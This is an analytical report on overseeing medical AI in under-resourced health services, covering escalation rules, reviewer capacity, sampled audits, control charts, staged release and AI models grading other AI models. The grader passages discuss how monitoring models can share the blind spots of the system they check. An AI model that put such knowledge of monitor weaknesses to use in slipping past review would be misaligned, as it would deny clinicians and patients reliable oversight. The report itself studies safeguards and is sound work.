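In the three countries with a consent exception, a clinic might avoid the restriction by getting a signed form. A programme could also use the word "solely" to argue that the restriction doesn't apply, because a nurse who passes on the software's result took part in the decision. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's advice counts as a decision. India's guidelines plainly forbid an AI on a telemedicine platform from counselling patients, but they may not cover a chatbot service that involves no doctors.

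Ghana and Tanzania also have data protection laws that let people object in writing to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Brown and Yamoah therefore go too far when they say that Tanzanian patients have no formal way to ask for human review.

### Who is liable when nobody reviewed the output?

Brown and Yamoah observe that accountability usually rests with the person who made the decision. A clinician who endorses an AI's output is accountable for it, but if nobody reviews the output, it is unclear who is accountable.

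A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose software misses a case of tuberculosis at a mobile clinic where the health worker followed the protocol. The patient would probably have a weak claim against the worker. The programme may be at fault if it chose a threshold without testing it locally, as may the manufacturer if it recommended a poor threshold or hid the error rate. But the patient would first have to discover that software had read the X-ray, then obtain the score and show that earlier treatment would have helped.

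Under product liability law, people who are harmed may not have to prove carelessness. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from unsafe or defective goods, and its definition of goods includes software. A court would still have to decide whether a missed case is a defect when the manufacturer states that the product misses one case in ten. India's 2019 consumer law excludes free services, which could leave users of a free health chatbot with less protection than paying patients.

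The European Union has gone further with new product liability rules that expressly include software and cover products sold from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A patient suing in Nairobi or Lagos can't count on the same help.

A human reviewer can become the easiest person to blame for an AI's errors. Vota describes an experiment in which people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. A government could instead make any organisation that uses AI without human review liable for the harm the AI's errors cause. This would answer Zielinski's objection without requiring a doctor at every consultation, and would give organisations a financial reason to hire reviewers where they would prevent the most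 harm. But the cost of insurance might drive out a small non-profit, as a strict review requirement might.

WHO's 2021 guidance raised another possibility, a compensation fund that pays injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. A fund could help patients whose claims would fail in court, but they would still need to find out that an AI had made a mistake. The fund would also give organisations using AI little reason to prevent errors unless they had to pay more into it when their systems caused more harm.

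## Which cases should go to the few people available?

A service with too few staff to check every output can still have people check some of them. Sending selected cases from the AI to a person is called escalation. The selection matters because a nurse who spends an hour on harmless questions has an hour less for a woman with pre-eclampsia. Gaube and colleagues include handover and error detection among the ways that oversight can reduce harm. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and error detection means a person spots a wrong output. Escalation handles handovers fairly well but is much worse at detecting errors, because a confidently wrong answer looks like any other answer and usually isn't escalated.

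### Danger signs and stated confidence

The simplest method is for clinicians to list the signs that a person must always review, such as bleeding in pregnancy or slow breathing in a newborn. The system then escalates any message that contains one. The method's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its own answer.

A list of danger signs fails when the software doesn't recognise one of them. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot built on GPT-4 for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. One worker asked by voice about a baby's slow breathing, and the transcription software turned *saans* (breath) into *saas* (mother-in-law). GPT-4 still interpreted the question correctly, but a rule that searched for the word "breathing" would have missed it. Lists also omit dangers that nobody thought of, and even the clinicians'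 rules at Noora missed 19% of emergencies in testing.

A second method is to escalate a case when the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold, say 80%. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath and colleagues checked this in their 16 systems, which gave a confidence percentage with every answer. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one would have the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, 16% to 26% of the answers were still wrong.

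Some of the systems barely varied their confidence. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and the researchers' procedure for choosing a threshold sent all of its cases to a person. If reviewers got 90% of cases right, as the researchers assumed, raising the combined accuracy of AI and reviewer to 85% meant reviewing more than 90% of cases with every system. These were difficult audits of hospital records, and confidence may be more informative for simpler questions. But in Brodeur and colleagues' Boston clinic study, AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on and had no relation to whether its diagnosis was right.

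A model's confidence also doesn't measure how dangerous a mistake would be. It may give a low-confidence answer about which local vegetables contain iron and a high-confidence answer that a headache is normal, even though a mistake about the headache could do more harm.

ASHABot used a crude version of the confidence threshold. It searched a set of approved documents, and when it found no answer it replied "I don't know" and forwarded the question to nurse-midwives. In a pilot with 374 questions, it gave that reply 75 times. Of its other answers, 9 were inaccurate and 17 were incomplete, and this rule would have sent none of those 26 to a midwife. Three of the inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. No measure of the model's confidence would have caught those, because the model had repeated its source correctly.

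### Deferral, disagreement and asking for a human

Neither method so far accounts for how accurate the human is. In learning to defer, which Chatrath and colleagues review, a model learns from past cases when to pass a case to a human. Suppose software reads 70% of blurred X-rays and 90% of clear ones correctly, while the clinical officer on duty reads 60% and 95% correctly. A confidence threshold would send the officer the blurred X-rays, which the software reads better, while a model that had learned to defer would send the clear ones.

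To learn this, the model needs past cases that record the software's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A clinic that has never had a reviewer has few of these. What the model learns may also stop being true when the clinic replaces the X-ray machine or the officer leaves, and the model can then keep, with high confidence, cases that it should send to a person.

Another option is to run two models and escalate any case that either calls urgent, so that every disagreement reaches a person. If each model misses 10% of urgent messages and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If half of each model's misses are shared, both will miss 5%, and those messages will not be escalated because the models agree. Models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, just as two X-ray programs may both misread old scars. Using two models can also increase false alarms, since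 two models that each wrongly flag 6% of routine messages could together flag nearly 12%.

The last method lets users ask for a human at any time. It takes few resources to offer, and users can catch replies that plainly miss the point. But they have no reason to ask for a human when wrong advice sounds calm and plausible.

Health workers may also prefer asking a chatbot. Some ASHABot users said supervisors had scolded them for not knowing basic things, and they liked being able to ask in private. One had mixed up the vaccines of two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, during a chaotic session. The chatbot told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept visiting the children at home to check that they were well. The advice may have been fine, but this was a medication error involving two infants,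 and she chose not to ask a human about it. A fixed rule that sent every vaccine mix-up to a nurse would have had this one reviewed.

For a small service, I would therefore expect staff to start with messages that contain fixed danger signs or ask for a human, and to use the model's stated confidence only to choose what to review in any remaining time. This would still miss an urgent message that matches no rule if the model confidently calls it routine and the sender doesn't question that. Staff can find such messages only by checking some of the ones that nothing flagged.

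### The queue has to fit the staff

Whatever the method, the number of flagged cases per day multiplied by the minutes each one takes must be no more than the staff minutes available for review. If *F* is the number of flagged cases, *m* the minutes per case and *H* the staff hours per day, then

*F* × *m* ≤ 60 × *H*.

When flagged cases need more review time than the staff have, either the queue grows or the staff speed up. PROMPTS has 18 nurses, who provide about 103 hours a day. If each of its 1,050 flagged messages a day took seven minutes, the nurses would need about 122 hours. They would fall behind by nearly 170 messages a day, and after a week a new urgent message would join a queue of almost 1,200. In practice the nurses would probably start skimming, and review would become nominal without anyone deciding that it should.

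Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports that Jacaranda tracks the share of incoming helpdesk messages that staff resolve. A fall in that share is an early warning that more messages are arriving than staff can handle. A steady share is less informative, because staff can also maintain it by rushing.

How many messages should the software flag? NPR reports that the service receives 15,000 messages a day and that the software flags 7% of them. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose that 150 of the messages are urgent and that the service could lower its threshold to flag 14% instead.

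| | 7% flagged | 14% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for nurses to review | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Share of urgent messages caught | 95% | 98% |
| Urgent messages missed | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| Minutes per message with 103 staff hours | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The extra 1,050 reviews find 4 or 5 more urgent messages, or one for about every 230 reviews. At 5.9 minutes per review, each additional urgent message takes about 23 hours of work to find. That work would cost roughly US$110 at the earlier estimate of 8 cents a minute for a clinical officer. This seems a reasonable price for reaching a woman who may be bleeding, but the service would have to hire another 18 nurses.

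If the service lowers the threshold without hiring anyone, each message gets half as much time. Suppose nurses with 5.9 minutes per message recognise 95% of the urgent messages in their queue. With 2.9 minutes, they would need to recognise at least 92% for the lower threshold to help. A drop of just under three percentage points would cancel the benefit of the software's higher sensitivity.

ASHABot, an Indian chatbot for health workers, shows how easily reviewers can fall behind even when the workload is small. It forwarded 264 questions to 15 nurse-midwives over 107 days, about two and a half a day. Because the midwives had limited training, the system waited until at least three of them agreed on an answer, so every question took up several people's time. It sent them 6,915 requests, of which they accepted 1,491. They reached agreement on 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours, by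 which time the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere. The midwives had no time set aside for reviewing, and some worried about being held accountable for what they wrote.

CataractBot, which answers questions from cataract patients and their families at an eye hospital in Bangalore, did better. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed it for 24 weeks. Five doctors and two patient coordinators had about 11 answers a day to check between them. They left only 1.3% of the medical answers unchecked, but 25% of those about logistics, such as when to arrive. Most of the unchecked answers were to questions that came in a surge on the day before surgery, when anxious relatives asked the same thing repeatedly. The capacity rule therefore has to hold at the busiest time, because a daily average can hide a surge.

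The coordinators also had little incentive to keep up. Correcting a general answer improved the chatbot's knowledge base and saved them work later, but answering one patient's "When is my surgery?" did not. Connecting the chatbot to the hospital's appointment system would remove many of those questions from the queue, and may be a better use of money than hiring another reviewer.

### Advice that waits for a clinician

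Escalation reduces the number of cases a person sees. Another option is delayed review, in which the AI takes the patient's history at any hour and a clinician checks the advice later, perhaps with ten other cases in one sitting.

CataractBot and a Google system tested in 2025 take opposite approaches to this. CataractBot replies within about nine seconds, marks the answer as unverified and sends it to a doctor or coordinator to check. Checks took 160 minutes on average, and if the first expert hadn't responded after three hours, the question also went to a second. Patients can act on a wrong answer before it is corrected. When one patient asked about oily food after surgery, the chatbot suggested keeping to their regular diet, and a doctor later corrected the answer, advising them to avoid oily food. A correction nearly three hours later could be useless in an emergency.

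The Google system withholds advice until a doctor has reviewed it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE so it could ask questions but not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent, running on the same Gemini 2.0 Flash model, screened each reply and rewrote any that contained individual advice. After the conversation, the system wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor read both beside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

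The researchers tried this with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restriction. Experienced doctors reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had produced it. They accepted AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the gap probably exaggerates AMIE's advantage.

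The doctors' review added little measurable benefit. According to independent raters, the doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The doctors also corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care, which the ratings may not have captured well. But the raters thought the doctors had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43% of cases. This is a known problem when a reviewer is weaker than the machine at part of the task.

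A reviewer also can't see what the AI never asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning-sign questions the case writers had listed. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, and nobody would ask every question on such a list. But if a patient has chest pain and the AI doesn't ask about it, the note will look complete.

Delayed review would save useful time in a clinic, but not nearly enough for a service with thousands of messages a day. Checking AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, so a doctor who could handle 10 consultations could review about 17. The doctors also found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

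The Boston clinic study, sometimes mentioned alongside this one, didn't test delayed approval, because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat. The patients then saw a clinician within five days. Doctors watched the chats live and spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. The first two kinds of help might come too late if the doctor read the transcript the next morning.

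AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients, but its first suggestion was right for only 55. A clinician who approved the first suggestion without checking it would have been wrong for the other 43. Evaluators rated AMIE's plans as about as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Those weaknesses would matter more in a clinic with few tests available.

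The study also showed that a later check can easily be missed. Clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance. The patients still saw a clinician. When there is no appointment and the transcript goes unread, the patient either receives advice that nobody has checked or, if the system holds advice until someone approves it, keeps waiting for it.

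Holding advice back is therefore safer for a rash or a change of medication, where a day's wait does little harm, but dangerous for a haemorrhage. A phone service could hold back only its advice to stay at home for nurses to check, up to the number of messages they could read.

### Could nurses in one country check messages from another?

If a case can wait hours for review, a clinician in another location can review it. PROMPTS now runs in Kenya and in parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, so those countries could conceivably share a team of nurses, and the region has many trained health workers without jobs.

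Sharing one team of nurses would help with uneven demand. Suppose each of four countries receives an average of 25 flagged messages an hour, arriving at random. To keep up in about 98% of hours, each country needs enough nurses for 35 messages, or 140 across all four. A shared team would receive an average of 100 an hour and need capacity for only about 120, so it would need a seventh fewer nurses. The saving would be smaller if surges coincided, for example because every country sent its appointment reminders at the same time. The time difference between the four countries is at most three hours, so a shared team would still need people to work at night.

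The team would have to be divided by language. PROMPTS handles English, Swahili and Sheng in Kenya, and Jacaranda has built versions for speakers of Twi and Hausa. A Kenyan nurse could probably read a Tanzanian woman's message in Swahili, but not a Ghanaian woman's in Twi. She could try using machine translation, but it might hide the error she was supposed to catch.

Local knowledge is harder to share. Jay Patel of Jacaranda told NPR that if you give a Kenyan the Nigerian answer to a question about nutrition, "you're going to get laughed out of the room". A nurse who escalates an emergency also needs to know which hospital is open and whether an ambulance will come. Even the doctors at the Bangalore eye hospital disagreed about how long patients should wait before washing their hair, and the chatbot gave different answers to the same question. Reviewers from four health systems would need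 an agreed protocol for each country.

The law may also stop a clinician from treating someone across a border. In the Boston study, the clinic had to cancel one patient's remote appointment because she was outside Massachusetts that day. A shared service would need each country to recognise the others' nursing licences, or to let nurses check an AI's general advice without counting as the patient's clinician. It would also need to settle who is responsible when a nurse in Nairobi approves bad advice for a woman in Kumasi.

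No published trial appears to have tested this kind of shared review. It would be easier to begin with chest X-rays than with texts about pregnancy, because images need no translation and a few days' delay matters less for tuberculosis than for bleeding. A radiologist abroad could read X-rays that scored just below a programme's threshold, even if a mobile clinic with no internet connection had to upload them at the end of the week. The programme would then have to find the patients again, which staff in the KwaZulu-Natal pilot could not always do.

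## How can quality be watched without reviewing every case?

Escalation sends reviewers the cases that look risky, but it doesn't measure how often the system is wrong in the rest. Estimating that error rate requires a sampled audit, in which experts review a random sample of past outputs. An audit usually comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it helps a clinic chain or ministry decide whether to keep, fix or switch off the system.

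### How large a sample?

If a clinician reads 299 random answers and finds none harmful, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%. This is because, if the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding no harmful answers among *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is just under 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 299. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 answers, again with none harmful. In general, when none of *n* answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

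If each answer takes three minutes to check, the smaller audit takes 15 hours and the larger one 150 hours. At the earlier estimate of 8 cents a minute for a clinical officer's time, they would cost about US$72 and US$720.

The required sample barely depends on the size of the service. An audit of 299 answers is as informative about Rwanda's hypothetical 14.4 million answers a year as about one day's messages at PROMPTS, so audits are especially efficient for large services. If the audit finds no harmful answers, the harmful rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 14.4 million is 144,000 answers a year, so that result might not reassure a ministry.

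Requiring a sample with no harmful answers also fails many decent systems. If 0.5% of a system's answers are harmful, an auditor who reads 299 answers has a 78% chance of finding at least one harmful one. A programme that allows one harmful answer in the sample needs to read 473 answers to support the same claim that the harmful rate is below 1%.

These figures assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same clinic or about the same disease tend to be alike. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this in planning their panel review of Penda's tool by counting 1,500 records as 750 independent ones, which is enough to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point. An auditor with time for 300 answers should therefore spread them across many clinics and weeks.

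### Deciding which clinics need attention

A supervisor can often decide which clinics to visit without knowing the precise error rate of each. Health programmes in poor countries have long used lot quality assurance sampling for this. The method comes from factories, where inspectors checked a few items from each batch, or lot, and then accepted or rejected the whole batch.

In a vaccination programme, a lot might be the area that one supervisor covers. The supervisor checks 19 randomly chosen children, and the area passes if at least 13 are vaccinated. An area where 80% of children are vaccinated will fail about 7% of the time, and an area where only 50% are vaccinated will pass about 8% of the time. A sample of 19 is far too small to measure coverage precisely, but it can usually distinguish an area with high coverage from one with low coverage.

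For an AI service, a lot could be a clinic, a language or a software version. Suppose an auditor reads 50 outputs from each lot and investigates any lot with three or more harmful ones.

| True share of harmful outputs | Chance that the auditor investigates |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 89% |

The rule works well for very good and very bad lots, but a lot with 5% harmful outputs is about as likely to pass as to fail. Reading 50 outputs takes two and a half hours, so a chain of 16 clinics would need 40 hours. The auditor could also combine the 800 outputs to estimate an overall error rate, as long as busier clinics were given more weight.

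The choice of lots (the groups of cases to sample) matters because the same software tends to make the same errors at every clinic. If a chatbot is worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, and every clinic uses both languages equally, comparing clinics won't reveal the difference. The auditor would have to sample by language instead. In the Swiss mammography study, it would have been useful to group cases by make of machine.

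### Noticing a change

An audit covers only one period, and the system may change afterwards. A control chart plots a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit, usually set three standard deviations above and below its normal level. Staff investigate when a point falls outside the limits and ignore ordinary variation inside them.

Suppose a service audits 100 random outputs a week and normally finds 5% harmful. The upper limit on a control chart would be about 11.5%, so 12 or more harmful outputs in a week would trigger an investigation. If the true rate stayed at 5%, this would happen by chance about once every four and a half years. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the chart would have a 30% chance of triggering each week, and staff would wait a little over three weeks on average. A cumulative sum chart can detect small changes sooner because it adds up the excess from several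 slightly bad weeks.

Charting totals requires no clinicians. At PROMPTS, where the software flags 7% of 15,000 messages a day, chance alone would make the daily share vary between about 6.4% and 7.6%. The actual share varies more, for instance after a batch of appointment reminders, so a service should set the chart's limits from its own past data.

A chart like this would have shown the drop in flags in the Swiss mammography study. It would have missed the failing X-ray programme in the earlier invented example, because a drop that small would often happen by chance. A chart also can't reveal an error present from the first day, because the line stays flat.

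An average can hide a problem too. Penda's overall rate of unresolved red alerts fell once managers began coaching staff, but Korom and colleagues found that the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, while most others improved. Tracking each clinician's rate separately would have shown that.

The rate also tracked errors in diagnosis and treatment better than errors in the choice of laboratory tests. Doctors found testing errors in 29% of visits that ended on red and 31% of those that ended on green, so fewer red alerts about tests would not have meant better testing.

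### Testing more people just below the threshold

Screening programmes have to find missed cases among people the software cleared, and most of those people are healthy. People who score just below the threshold are more likely to be ill than people who score near zero, so a programme can find more missed cases by testing more people who score just below the threshold.

The invented X-ray programme cleared 7,870 people in its first year, including 30 who were ill. Suppose 1,500 of those cleared scored just below the threshold, 20 of them ill, and the other 6,370 scored lower. Testing 500 people at random would find about two ill people. Testing 400 from the group just below the threshold and 100 from the rest would find five or six.

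To estimate the total number of missed cases, the programme has to count each person tested near the threshold as about four people and each low scorer tested as 64. About 85% of the time, the 100 tests on low scorers would find nobody ill, and the programme would estimate roughly 20 missed cases when there were 30. If the tests found one ill person, the estimate would be more than 80.

A split of 200 and 300 would find only about three ill people but would give a steadier estimate of the total. The best split depends on whether the programme mainly wants to find patients or to measure its software. Either way, it should keep testing some low scorers, because they include the ill people the software rated least likely to be ill.

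### Penda's audit of 100 cases

An audit's findings also depend on who reads the cases and what they count as harm. Soon after Penda introduced AI Consult in 2024, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases. Korom and colleagues report that the team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and the remaining case had too little documentation to judge. These results gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further.

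The quality team's audit found no harmful responses among 99, which suggests a rate below 3%. The later panel of doctors found harmful advice in 7.8% of responses. If that had been the true rate during the audit, and the quality team had judged as the panel did, the audit would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding none. Luck can't explain the gap, so the two reviews must have differed in their raters, definitions, prompts or periods.

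A plausible explanation is that the quality team counted only serious problems. The panel rated only 2.5% of responses as major safety concerns, and at that rate the team would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. Omissions explain less. The panel counted a failure to mention an important diagnosis as harmful, but even without all 37 of those responses, the rate of harmful responses would have been 5.3%, and the team would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding none.

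The scoring system may also have hidden some harm. The quality team gave each response one overall mark, so a response with several paragraphs of good advice and one unsuitable drug could still have earned a 4. But the panel had to judge separately whether each response contained anything harmful.

The quality team worked for Penda and later helped build the next version of the tool. The panel's doctors came from outside Penda, although its human resources department recruited them.

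The reviews may not have covered the same kind of response. The panel read only answers to the longest of the tool's four prompts, and these ran to several paragraphs, which left more room for mistakes. By then, officers may also have been using the tool for harder cases. The model could also have changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, three months after Penda launched the tool, so an audit in the first weeks would have judged an older model. Having both groups rate the same responses would show how much of the gap came from the raters, but nobody has done this.

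Planting outputs with known errors among the real ones shows how many errors auditors miss. If they recognise only half of the planted errors, finding no errors in a sample of 299 real outputs shows that the error rate is below 2%, not below 1%. False alarms raise the reported rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful and auditors flag all of them plus 2% of the good ones, they will report a rate of about 3%. Agweyu and colleagues checked their raters without planting errors. They had every panel member score 30 practice records against answers that four doctors had agreed on, and had a second person rate a random tenth of the cases.

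### Using one model to grade another

An automated grader is an AI model that scores another AI system's outputs. It can read every output within minutes, which no audit team can do. But it may overlook the same mistakes as the system it grades.

Korom and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, as graders of clinicians' notes from the Penda study. The models received the same instructions as the doctors who rated the visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had AI Consult, according to each kind of rater.

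| Type of error | Doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

For treatment, the 95% confidence interval was 19% to 24% with GPT-4.1's ratings and 7% to 18% with the doctors' ratings, so the intervals don't overlap. GPT-4.1's interval is narrower because the model could rate all the visits, while the doctors rated a sample. Rating more visits reduces random error but not a grader's bias.

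GPT-4.1's ratings may overstate how much the tool reduced treatment errors. Notes from clinicians with the tool sometimes contained advice from GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, and GPT-4.1 may have rated those notes more favorably for that reason. The doctors' ratings may understate the reduction, because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When raters mark errors partly at random, a real difference between two groups looks smaller than it is. The true fall in treatment errors could lie between the two figures.

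The AI graders agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. On whether a history contained an error, agreement was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a doctor and 0.26 between two doctors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a substitute for a doctor as another doctor is, but that is a low standard because the doctors agreed only weakly with each other.

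A programme can correct a grader's estimate of how many answers are harmful by having people check random samples of both the answers it passed and the ones it flagged. Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 answers. Clinicians check 100 of the flagged answers and find 40 harmful, then check 200 of the others and find 2 harmful. That suggests about 200 harmful answers among the flagged and 95 among the rest, or 3% overall. Counting the grader's flags alone would have given 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the answers the grader passed, because 2 out of 200 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 340 harmful answers among the 9,500.

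### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, combines automated graders with human review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's AI coach, which clients use between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

A second model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, while the coach prepares its reply. If it finds a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist. A grader later scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then review a selection, starting with safety events. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and also read a random sample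 of unflagged conversations.

The reviewers found problems that Grow Therapy could fix. The safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so staff changed its thresholds. The coach was also taking clients' side in arguments with friends and family. Staff traced this to the coach's memory of earlier conversations, shortened that memory and measured an improvement.

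Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the grader had flagged as in the others. Scult and colleagues conclude that the grader catches a substantial proportion of the problems, but that depends on what share of conversations it flags, which they don't report. If it flags 5%, it catches only about 17% of the poor conversations, compared with half if it flags 20%. They also don't report an overall error rate or how many conversations people read.

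In 62% of conversations, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end. A coach that agreed with everything they said might produce the same result, so a fault could improve the score on this automated measure.

Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it. Grow Therapy's clients already have a therapist who can receive an alert, but most users of a health chatbot in rural Ghana do not. Reviewing a random sample alongside the flagged conversations would transfer most easily to that setting. Reviewers should work in short sessions, because Scult and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

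### Calling patients back

Audits and grading cover only what is in the record. If a patient never mentioned her chest pain, or the clinician didn't write it down, the advice can look fine. A follow-up call can reveal that she got worse.

Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit. Staff ask whether they feel better and whether they have since gone to another clinic or pharmacy, which can mean the first visit missed something. In the study by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

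Only about 39% of patients answered the phone. The two groups answered at the same rate, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but the overall figure could be far too low because someone in hospital is less likely to pick up. If the patients who didn't answer were twice as likely to be unwell as those who did, the true figure for the AI group would be about 6%. Persistent calling helps. The later randomised trial at Penda, where research assistants made the calls, recorded outcomes for 96% of patients.

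A phone service could call a random sample of the women it had advised to stay at home. If 39% answered, it would need to call about 770 women to reach 299. At five minutes each, the completed calls would take 25 hours, plus time for the unanswered ones. Unlike an audit, the calls could help some of the women the software had wrongly reassured, if staff made them within a day or two instead of after eight days.

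### Releasing a system in stages

Programmes can't afford to check every output permanently, but they may be able to do so for the first few hundred patients. Utah is using this approach for an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The state's pilot with Nolla Health began in October 2026. It has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

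For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews every decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that second-stage reviews are daily and that the stage covers 500 patients, so it may continue past the 500th patient.

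The risks are already low because the AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients put on their skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier use.

If physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none among the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The stages can therefore catch common faults before many people are exposed, but a dangerous error that occurs once in 2,000 prescriptions would probably be missed. Public accounts of the pilot also don't specify how many errors would stop it from moving to the next stage.

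Another Utah pilot, for repeat prescriptions, does have such limits. According to DevStyler, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, reviewed in advance, and on 99% of the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards. A system that physicians disagreed with 3% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test, but almost no chance of passing the second. Both tests depend on physicians judging independently, and a physician who sees the AI's decision first may go along with it. A better test would have some physicians decide before seeing the AI's decision.

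Healthesystems describes Doctronic's agreement with Utah on repeat prescriptions as having a stage of 250 patients and then one of 1,000. After that, physicians check 5% to 10% of the decisions each month. A percentage is an odd way to set the size of an audit, because precision depends on the number of cases checked. Five percent of 200 prescriptions is 10, which is too few to show much, while 5% of 100,000 is 5,000, more than most audits need.

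Utah also tells companies what to report. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals. Doctronic must send a random sample of cases and report any complaint or harm it learns of. It must also give users a way to complain directly to the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement also lets outside auditors check the results.

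Those conditions address a problem that Agweyu and colleagues raise: developers have little reason to take on the burden of monitoring unless a regulator requires it. A health ministry that can't yet regulate AI could put similar terms in a purchase contract.

The pilots have critics. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device.

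Staged release is appealing in a country with few doctors because most of the work comes at the start. Reviewing 500 cases at three minutes each takes 25 hours, and a ministry could borrow a few clinicians for a week to do it. But the results apply only to the system the clinicians reviewed, so the programme should return to an earlier stage if it adopts a new model, language or X-ray machine.

The programme should also test its review rule on new cases. If staff try ten confidence thresholds on the same 500 cases and keep the one that looks best, some of its success on those cases will be luck. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by choosing a rule on one set of cases and then testing it, unchanged, on another.

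### Choosing a method

A small service with five clinician-hours a week could start by reviewing 100 random outputs each week. This would add a point to its control chart every week and complete an audit of 300 outputs every three weeks. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming three minutes per review and five minutes per completed call.

| Method | Staff time | What it detects | What it misses | How soon |
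|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 15 hours for 299 outputs | The overall rate of errors that auditors recognise | Very rare errors, and facts missing from the record | When the audit ends, often weeks after the error |
| Lot quality assurance sampling | 2.5 hours for each clinic, language or version | Lots with very high error rates | Moderately bad lots | After each round |
| Control chart of totals | Minutes a week | Sudden changes in how much the system flags | Errors present from the start, and changes that affect only a few ill people | Within days |
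| Control chart of audited outputs | 5 hours a week for 100 outputs | A rise in the error rate | Small changes | About three weeks if a 5% rate doubles |
| Extra tests just below the threshold | Laboratory time for 500 tests | Missed patients with borderline scores | Most missed patients with very low scores | When the test results arrive |
| Automated grader | 15 hours to check 300 of its scores | Common faults, across all outputs | Mistakes that the grader shares with the system | Within minutes, before any human check |
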